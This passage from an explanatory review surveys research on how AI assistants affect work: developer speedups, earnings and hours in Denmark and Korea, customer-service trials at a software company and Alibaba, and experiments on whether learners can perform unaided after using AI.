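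METR regards these factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The model's estimates were usually longer than those people gave for the same transcripts, and the staff's own end-of-day estimates of their speedup were also lower. Some of the work would not have been done without AI, and in one person's sample of eight pull requests, it made up about 47% of the estimated hours. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. A researcher who codes four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other half in meetings gets through 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours of work, a factor of 2.5.

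Epoch AI, a research group, applied the same method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. No one could write that much unaided in a day, so AI evidently expands what some people produce. This does not show whether the extra code is worth as much as the code they would otherwise have written.

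Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The gap is consistent with people filling some of their time with work that is quick to do but not very important.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and those with good experiences of AI may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the slowdown in the first trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

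Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents must have more than doubled what the company's researchers achieve, if a line of code is worth as much and does as much as it did before. That is a big assumption, because AI can easily produce wordier code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

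METR researchers then spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how they analyse the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Faster model improvement also doesn't necessarily leave Anthropic's employees better off.

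### Who gets the saved time

Participants in the Argentine experiment could earn about $18 in supermarket vouchers. The researchers grouped people by education level and access to AI, then paid the top-scoring third of each group the full amount, the middle third half and the bottom third nothing. AI greatly improved the average answer but couldn't raise the average payment, because everyone was competing with people who had the same tools. The researchers chose this rule partly for fairness. Wages don't follow it exactly, but a worker may gain little bargaining power from becoming faster if all their colleagues do too.

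Joan could spend the three hours a week she saves on preparing more quotes, but that would benefit her only if her pay rose. If she went home early instead, official records might show shorter hours. Longer breaks and more enjoyable work would also make her better off, but they wouldn't appear in figures for output, pay or hours.

The best evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect. They compared changes in earnings between workers who took up chatbots and workers who didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting gaps between the two groups, such as users having always been better paid. It can still mislead if users' pay was already growing at a different rate for some other reason.

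Imas reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, with confidence intervals that rule out effects larger than 2%. Lack of use doesn't explain this, since 93% of workers in firms that provided a chatbot and training had used AI at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Those workers may have overestimated their savings, as METR's developers did. Or they may have saved time that doesn't show up in the records, because recorded hours don't distinguish a busy afternoon from a quiet one. Some of the time also went into new work. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and the share was 17% where employers encouraged chatbot use.

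A minority may have gained more. People who took up chatbots were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster. They were too few to affect the average, and people who are ready to change jobs may also be quicker to try new tools. The Danish results run to the end of 2024, before coding agents were common, so they can't rule out larger effects on pay since then.

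In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 about things that official records miss. People who had used AI for work in the previous week said it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported little or no saving.

The researchers also asked people how much work they produced compared with before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not, on the whole, report a larger increase in output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day.

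Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. Leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. Suppose a typical person was busy for 85% of the workday and cut that busy time by 3.8%. If they stayed at work just as long, their leisure would rise by 3.2 points. Extra leisure at work therefore seems to account for less than half of the time saved. Some people may have gone home earlier, and some may have misreported their time.

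Errors in people's answers also make the near-zero correlation less reliable. If workers misjudge time savings as badly as METR's developers did, their answers are very noisy, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero even when a real link exists. The survey had no control group, so users had to estimate both changes by comparing the present with their imperfect memory of the past.

Suh and Oh also asked which tasks gave people a sense of achievement. AI increased the share of time spent on such tasks in some occupations and reduced it in others. A single task can determine whether the share rises or falls, because the task where AI saved a worker the most time accounted for about 70% of their total time saved. If Joan hates tax letters and enjoys working out quotes, an assistant that takes over the letters improves her week, but one that takes over the quotes could save her as many hours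 and leave her with the work she likes least.

Workers who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction. On a scale from −5 to 5, a 10% time saving was associated with an extra 0.39 points, compared with 0.07 for a 10% rise in output. This is consistent with people caring more about an easier day than about producing more for their employer. But workers rated their own time savings, output and satisfaction, and those who like AI may have overstated all three.

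Self-employed people keep what they earn, so higher productivity should benefit them more directly. Imas describes a five-month trial by Otis and colleagues with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got business advice from a GPT-4 assistant, and the others got a standard business guide. The assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well seemed to improve by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did 8 to 10% worse. In the Argentine experiment, where the researchers gave everyone the same problem to solve, the people who started behind gained most. The Kenyan owners, however, had to decide for themselves what to ask and which suggestions to follow.

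In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which roughly indicates what employees think AI is worth to them personally. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. The figure is also hard to interpret because most of the extra output belongs to the employer. METR suggests asking employers the same question and removing the tools from some workers for a month. Comparing what workers and employers would pay would give a first estimate of how they divide the gain.

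## Customer service trials and the difference between agents and customers

Customer service adds a third party, the customer, to the division between worker and employer. Suppose Joan's payroll software won't let her log in the day before wages are due, so she opens a chat with the company that sells it. Carlo, a support worker, or "agent", answers her. If an AI system suggests replies to Carlo, he is its user, and Joan may never know it exists. If the company replaces Carlo with a bot, Joan is the user. Joan wants to pay her staff, Carlo wants a bearable shift and his bonus, and the company wants to handle more customers for less money, so a trial can find a gain for one of them and miss a loss for another.

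### A staggered rollout to support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who supported small American businesses for a business software company. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the paper in 2025, but the AI assistant it studied dates from 2020 and used OpenAI's GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

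The company gave agents access gradually, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of agents. In the average team, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. This staggered rollout let researchers compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet.

However, managers chose who got access, and they chose agents who were already better. These agents resolved 2.0 issues an hour before they had the assistant, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. The researchers therefore compared each agent's performance with that agent's earlier record, and with other agents in the same month and at the same length of service. Adjusting for individual agents and their experience reduced the estimated gain from 0.47 resolved issues an hour (24%) to 0.30 (15%).

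As with the Danish figures on chatbots and pay, the result could still be misleading if the two groups were already improving at different rates, for instance because managers picked people who were just getting the hang of the job.

Agents who already have the tool can also make a poor comparison group. Suppose the assistant helps Carlo resolve 0.2 more issues an hour in January, his first month with it, and 0.4 more in February. His colleague Divya gets it in February and gains 0.2 that month. Both improved by 0.2 from January to February, so comparing their gains would suggest that the assistant did nothing for Divya. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with methods designed to avoid this error and got similar results.

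The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers had no information about its control group, so they compared the treated agents with all other agents who lacked the assistant. The estimates were again similar, but this comparison loses the main advantage of randomizing.

New agents gained the most. Those with less than a month in the job resolved about 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year showed no gain. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it after more than six. The most skilled agents resolved no more issues an hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The assistant's training gave extra weight to top agents' chats, so its suggestions may have added little to what they already knew, and they may have used its ready-made replies instead of writing better ones.

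### What the customers of those agents got

Issues resolved per hour measures Carlo's output. Agents had been handling about 2.4 chats an hour and resolving 82% of them, or 1.97 issues an hour. With the assistant, they handled 0.37 more chats an hour. At an unchanged resolution rate, the extra chats would add 0.30 resolved issues an hour, which is the whole measured gain. The resolution rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

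Joan was therefore about as likely as before to get back into her payroll software, though chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. Customer satisfaction didn't change. To measure it, the company surveyed customers after randomly chosen chats and subtracted the percentage who wouldn't recommend the agent from the percentage who would.

Customers became more polite. A language model scored their messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, previously about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Customer satisfaction stayed flat, so the friendlier tone is probably better evidence about agents' working days than about whether customers got their problems solved.

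Turnover among agents with less than six months' service was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%, which also suggests that the job improved. This evidence is weaker than the productivity result because an agent leaves only once, so the researchers can't compare agents with their own past. The company may also have favoured agents it expected to stay. Managers thought bonuses had probably risen, but warned that companies often raise targets when too many agents meet them.

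Sometimes the assistant failed for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had had it for some time still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than before they first got it. The advantage was small after one month and larger after three. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed it, but those who had often ignored them did not, so the first group had probably learned something. But outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. They also measure only chat length, so faster agents may have solved fewer problems.

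### Alibaba's randomized test

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a four-week test in early 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Alibaba randomly chose which agents got an assistant, which avoided the doubts about who gets a tool first. The test included 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, exchanges and other problems after a sale. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution to the 2,895 agents in the treatment group. The two groups handled 2.56 million chats, and customers rated 0.39 million of them from 1 to 5.

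Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 8.2% (about three seconds) and the length of the chat by 1.1% (about six seconds). Average ratings rose by 0.042 points, and the share of ratings that were 1 or 2 fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimate that using them in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points and shorten chats by about 4%.

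Customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days when agents used the assistant, which happened after about 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues convincingly attribute this to company rules, which fix what an agent may offer. Agents with the assistant still couldn't approve a refund that the rules forbid, so a customer with a broken drill got the same answer slightly sooner and perhaps more politely worded.

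Only about 15% of chats were rated. The assistant barely changed how often customers left a rating, but it could have changed which customers did. The average would rise by 0.042 if one rating in every 95 came from a delighted customer who gives a 5 instead of an angry one who gives a 1. That is about 16 of every 10,000 chats, and nobody's experience would have to change. There is no sign that this happened, but such a small gain in ratings is fragile evidence. Even if the gain is real, it averages only 0.006 points across all chats, assuming the customers who left no rating noticed no difference. The figures on repeat contact don't have this weakness, because Alibaba recorded repeat contact for every chat.

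The effects varied widely with the agents' earlier ratings. Among the bottom fifth of agents, average ratings rose by 0.81 points and chats were 5.9% shorter. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. When these agents used it, they spent longer in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. The extra repeat contacts came mostly within ten minutes, perhaps because customers had lost patience.

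These estimates may overstate the differences. Agents reach the top fifth partly by luck, such as a run of cheerful customers, and tend to do worse afterwards, while unlucky agents in the bottom fifth tend to do better. Comparing each fifth with untreated agents in the same fifth would remove this drift, but the paper's main equations include only a daily trend shared by all agents, so some of it may remain in the estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small losses in quality among the best agents, and no strong evidence of such drift in their data. So it is plausible that the assistant made top agents worse, but probably by less than 0.28 points.

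### Sales, returns and regret

Before a purchase, a shop wants to make the sale, while the customer wants something they will be glad to have bought. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran seven randomized experiments at a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform and a third worked for it.

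The largest effect on sales came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Of 44,614 customers with a question, two thirds got the chatbot and the rest got the platform's usual message that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, because more people bought something. In further experiments, it performed about as well as human staff. A chatbot that could pass customers to a person sold 11.5% more than human staff alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

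The chatbot could have raised sales by helping people find what they needed or by persuading them to buy things they didn't need. The researchers therefore tracked returns for a year and measured the share of reviews with four or five stars. Chatbot customers didn't return significantly more of their orders, and their reviews were, if anything, slightly better. In two other experiments, returns fell by 3.9% with AI-written product descriptions and by 11.4% with AI-written marketing messages.

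These checks could miss a good deal of regret. About 60 in every 1,000 customers bought something without the chatbot, and about 73 did with it. If customers returned 10% of ordinary purchases but 20% of the 13 extra ones, the overall return rate would rise only from 10% to about 12%, which an experiment with roughly 3,100 buyers could easily fail to detect. People also keep disappointing purchases because returning them is a nuisance, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

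In another of the experiments, AI helped sellers contest chargebacks, where a customer asks for a card payment to be reversed, and the sellers' success rate rose by 15%. Some of the customers' claims were presumably unjustified, but this success for the platform left customers with fair claims worse off.

### When a bot replaces the agent

In August 2024, Alibaba tested a bot that talked directly to Taobao's customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on this 17-day randomized trial with 647 workers. In one group, 302 workers supervised the bot while it handled chats about standard problems, and they handled the other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. Standard problems made up about 6% of the 680,676 chats in the data, which also cover the two weeks before the trial.

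For customers with standard problems, chats were about 15% shorter with the bot, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise wasn't statistically significant, so the researchers call it a limited effect, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. The rise was significant when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day. So the trial doesn't show that the bot solved problems as often as people did.

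The workers or a monitoring algorithm could transfer a chat from the bot to a person. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that a person handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the bot's chat | Share of the bot's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
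| The algorithm found the problem too hard for the bot | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Wang and colleagues report a 64.6% time saving in the first row, but they read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. A coefficient of −0.646 means chats were 48% shorter.

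The chats weren't randomly assigned to these rows. Angry customers may have been angry before the bot's first message, so the third row probably exaggerates the harm. The first row has the opposite bias because it includes only chats that went smoothly enough that nobody intervened. Even so, customers rated those chats much lower. The researchers attribute this to the bot's manner, since repeat contact didn't change. But some customers may have left without a solution and not tried again.

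When workers took over from the bot because the algorithm had detected frustration, they wrote fewer messages and looked less actively for a solution than in other takeovers, perhaps because they thought the chat was beyond saving. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a randomized trial by Zhang and Narayandas that followed 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. In that trial, AI only made suggestions to agents, but according to Wang and colleagues, it also did poorly when agents had to make up for an earlier service failure.

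In the bot trial, ratings fell among customers who got the bot but rose by 0.09 points among those whose problems were too unusual for it, apparently because workers had more attention to spare for them. The change across all chats wasn't significant, so a company that looked only at the overall average would miss the drop among customers who got the bot.

Newer bots may do better. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales bot called Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the bot. On 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the bot bought something or took a similar step, such as booking, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. The bot identified itself as AI and cost 1.8% as much per conversation as a person did. Returns and complaints stayed within limits Tannenbaum had set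 in advance.

The company had randomly assigned visitors to the bot or to a person, but this comparison includes only those who sent a message. That may have reintroduced selection bias, for instance if the bot's disclosure discouraged some people from writing. The main outcome is also a sale, so the result provides little evidence about customers who want a refund.

Surveys of people who have used such bots are less encouraging. RetailWire cites Qualtrics survey data in which about 20% of people who had used AI customer service got no benefit from it, four times the failure rate for AI use in general. MeriTalk reports that 80% of taxpayers in surveys by the US tax agency found its chatbots unhelpful. Neither figure comes with a comparison to human service, which also fails people, and the tax agency's chatbots may be simpler than current assistants.

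### Which records come closest to customer benefit

Repeat contact is the best measure of resolution in the Alibaba trials, but a company can lower it by frustrating customers until they give up. Suppose 1,000 people are owed refunds. Human agents settle 700 of the cases. Of the other 300 customers, 240 come back and 60 give up, so the repeat contact rate is 24%. A bot that keeps repeating itself settles only 600 cases. Of the other 400 customers, 200 come back and 200 give up. The repeat contact rate falls to 20%, although 100 fewer people have their money.

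This makes repeat contact a more trustworthy measure in Alibaba's first trial than in its second. Customers in both groups of the first trial dealt with a person, and the assistant gave them no obvious reason to stop trying. In the second trial, the bot may have discouraged customers from trying again. Other commonly used records have similar weaknesses.

| What the company logs | How it can improve while customers do worse |
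|---|---|
| Length of each chat | Agents or bots end chats early, or spread one problem over several chats |
| Issues resolved per hour | Agents mark problems as resolved too soon |
| Requests for a manager, or chats that reach a person | The company hides the option |
| Average rating | Unhappy customers leave before the rating screen |
| Sales | The bot talks people into things they don't need |
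| Product returns | The company makes returning things a nuisance |

Waiting times can mislead too. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that the average speed of answer on the US Social Security Administration's phone line was 13.3 minutes in June 2025, but callers who stayed on hold for an agent instead of asking for a callback waited 64.5 minutes. The agency used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, which would mislead anyone deciding whether to hold.

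The record that best reflects Joan's interest is whether she got what she came for. The payroll company can check whether she logged in that afternoon, and a shop can check whether it paid a refund. Companies would find it harder to improve these figures by frustrating people, as long as they count everyone who tried to get help, including those who hung up. Measuring each customer's total time from first contact to solution would also keep a company from looking faster by splitting one long chat into three short ones.

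Some customers will drop out of the records with their problem apparently unsolved. The company could ring a random sample of them to find out how many fixed it themselves and how many gave up. It could also check whether they are still customers a year later, which the main results of these trials don't cover. Customer retention is a useful measure for a shop, because unhappy customers can go elsewhere, but not for a tax office, since Joan can't take her tax questions to another one.

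## What users can do once the assistant is removed

Outages at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied provided some evidence of how support agents worked without their assistant. Other researchers remove the assistant deliberately.

Their trials have three steps. People practise a task, with or without an assistant according to random assignment. The researchers then remove the assistant, and everyone takes the same test unaided. Practice scores measure how well people perform with the assistant, and the test measures what they can do alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for a person's unaided ability before a period of use and K₁ for their ability afterwards, so the change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. The effect of the assistant on ability is then:

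average ΔK of people who practised with it − average ΔK of people who practised without it

Suppose a college teaches two randomly assigned classes to price building work, and both start out pricing 3 quotes in 10 correctly. After a month, the class taught without an assistant gets 7 right. The class taught with one gets 9 right when it can use the assistant and 5 when it can't. Its students have improved by 2 quotes on their own, but they would have improved by 4 if they had learned without the assistant, so the assistant's effect on their unaided skill is −2. Most of the trials below measure this kind of shortfall, where users learn less than they would have, rather than a loss of skills they already had.

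### A school experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

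The school had placed students in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each whole class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chat window running GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

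The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each tool. Adding them together gives these results:

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (−1%) |

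The 17% drop with GPT Base is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 SD. The paper's standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 10 points, so the harm could have been anywhere from slight to nearly twice the estimate. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points worse than the control group to 2 points better. Students who had GPT Tutor's hints did far better during practice than those with a textbook but learned about as much, although they believed they had done better on the exam.

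Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed learning because students copied its solutions without working through them. Chat records show that students mostly asked it for the answer. GPT Base could also have taught students wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for it directly. If that were the main cause, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but the researchers found no evidence of this. The trial can't fully separate the two causes, because GPT Tutor had better information and also responded to students differently.

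The exam came straight after practice, so the result doesn't show how much students remembered a month later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also said they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a more recent trial in a course on mathematical proof, also found that AI improved assisted work without improving unaided work, but it found no clear harm. Students with early access to an AI support system got higher homework marks, then averaged 70.0 on a midterm taken without AI, compared with 71.5 for those still waiting for access, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

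### Giving up sooner

A person may do badly on an unaided test because they can't solve the problems or because they don't try. Liu, Christian and colleagues tried to measure both in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay. The later experiments used the same design with other problems.

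| Experiment | Solved unaided, AI group and control group | Effect in SD units (95% interval) | Skipped, AI group and control group | Effect in SD units (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% and 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% and 11% | +0.27 (+0.04 to +0.51) |
| Fractions, 667 people | 71% and 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% and 7% | +0.10 (−0.07 to +0.26) |
| Reading, 201 people | 76% and 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% and 1% | +0.42 (+0.11 to +0.72) |

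The 17-point gap in the first row is unreliable. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. If all of those people had been kept and had solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

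Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. They then excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance. The reading experiment, which also began with a test, found clear differences in both measures, but it was the smallest of the three.

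Together the experiments are good evidence that people do somewhat worse just after losing an AI that supplied answers. The evidence that they give up sooner is weaker, because participants could skip without penalty and some may have been annoyed at losing a tool that had been doing the work. They might have tried harder with a grade or a job at stake. Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, so the experiments don't show whether the effect wears off by the next day or builds up over months of use.

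### Asking for answers and thinking aloud

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. This gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each approach, rather than a benefit of hints. Those who said they hadn't used GPT-5 at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both had practised without AI. People who turn down answers from an AI are probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the easy opening problems didn't differ significantly.

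Li, Bianchi and colleagues examined these habits more closely in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026). They had people solve a board game puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, then solve similar puzzles alone. In the larger of the two comparisons, 111 people played Othello with the assistant and 100 played without it throughout. The researchers classified each message by what the player was doing, such as asking for the next move or explaining a plan.

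Players who more often thought aloud, for example by saying which square they favoured and why, did better in the unaided games (correlation +0.36). Those who more often asked what to play did better with the assistant (+0.38) but worse without it (−0.22). A company that judged its users by their assisted scores would therefore reward a habit associated with weaker unaided play.

Players who had used the assistant did no better or worse on average than the comparison group in the unaided games. Those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.8 more discs than the comparison group, on a 64-square board. The researchers found no sign that these players had started out more skilled, but their measures of initial skill predicted later scores poorly. People who think aloud may also be more interested in the game. The researchers recruited only people who could write a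 good prompt.

An experiment could settle this by requiring some players to explain their reasoning before the assistant replies. Another way to change people's habits is to vary the cost of asking for help. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Comparing later unaided scores between the low-cost and high-cost conditions would avoid comparing people who chose to ask with people who chose not to.

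### Tutoring that improved unaided results

Some trials have found that using AI improves what people can later do without it. The largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that asked questions, practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or at least a term later, and compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor.

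In an analysis of class averages, the tools raised scores on supervised, AI-free exams by 0.26 SD (95% interval 0.02 to 0.51), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. An analysis of individual students gave 0.32 SD, but it left out students in the AI classes who didn't consent to share their data, and weaker students may have been more likely to refuse. The class averages include everyone, so 0.26 is the safer estimate. Course evaluations didn't improve, so a university that relied on them would have missed the gain.

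The researchers dropped ten class terms from the exam analysis because students could have used AI in those exams. This exclusion was unplanned but sensible, since the scores wouldn't have measured unaided ability. Instructors knew when they were using tools they had invented, and may have taught with more energy as a result. Students in the control classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial estimates what purpose-built tools add to student life in 2025 and 2026, which already includes AI.

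An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a later test without AI, the control group scored 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. About a third of that gain could reflect cheating, which was more common in the AI group. But a week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead on a new test without AI.

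These students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, whereas the Turkish students mostly asked GPT Base for answers. Their time was also largely fixed. AI didn't change how long they spent learning, and they used the time it saved on drafting to read and search. At home, students can use AI to finish early, an option the laboratory students didn't have. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, links the arrival of ChatGPT to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them.

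Contractor and Reyes also compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments, and report an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The average covers tutors, open chatbots and quite different comparison conditions, so it doesn't predict the effect of any particular product. *StudentBench* (2026), for example, compared AI tutors with human tutors, a much harder comparison than a textbook, and found that students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, learned equally well from both.

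### Whether a missing skill is a harm

Some people count it as a harm when an assistant leaves someone less able to do a task alone. Others compare this to forgetting long division after buying a calculator, and say it matters only if the assistant may be unavailable or the user needs the skill to check its work.

Both sides need to know whether the shortfall lasts, but few trials have tested people after a delay. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students kept most of their gain for a week. But Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points below the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. Researchers could also measure how quickly people catch up, because a skill that Joan can recover in an afternoon is a much smaller loss than one that takes a year to rebuild.

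Nearly all of this evidence concerns people learning something new. The best-known study of experienced workers is about endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients examined before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't significantly decline. The study is therefore weak evidence that the doctors lost skill, but it is a reason to run a randomized trial.

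How much it matters that users do worse without the assistant depends on how often it is unavailable. Suppose Joan would price 90 quotes in 100 correctly if she had never had an assistant, but after a year with one she gets only 70 right unaided, while the assistant gets 95 right. She still gets more quotes right overall than if she had never had it, unless it is unavailable for more than a fifth of them. A log of outages, lapsed subscriptions and jobs where clients forbid AI would show how close she is to that threshold. But averages can mislead when mistakes have serious consequences. Bastani and colleagues point out that US aviation regulators advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed.

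Skill can be valuable even if the assistant is never absent, because users need it to check the assistant's work. If Joan has kept her skill, she might catch 4 of the 5 wrong quotes in 100 and send out 99 good ones. If she has lost it, she might catch 2 and send out 97, which is still better than the 90 she would manage without the assistant, but worse than if she had stayed in practice while using it. The difference shrinks as assistants make fewer mistakes, unless the remaining mistakes are harder to spot or more expensive.

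According to InfoQ (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. AI use impaired their ability to read and debug code, which people need to supervise a coding assistant. But the quiz didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they would miss at work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which people judge new AI claims after a period of assistance.

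The calculator comparison also leaves out skills that people need in order to learn other skills. Liu and colleagues argue that someone who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra. Researchers could test this by checking whether students who practised with AI learn more slowly in the next course, even when they still have AI to help.

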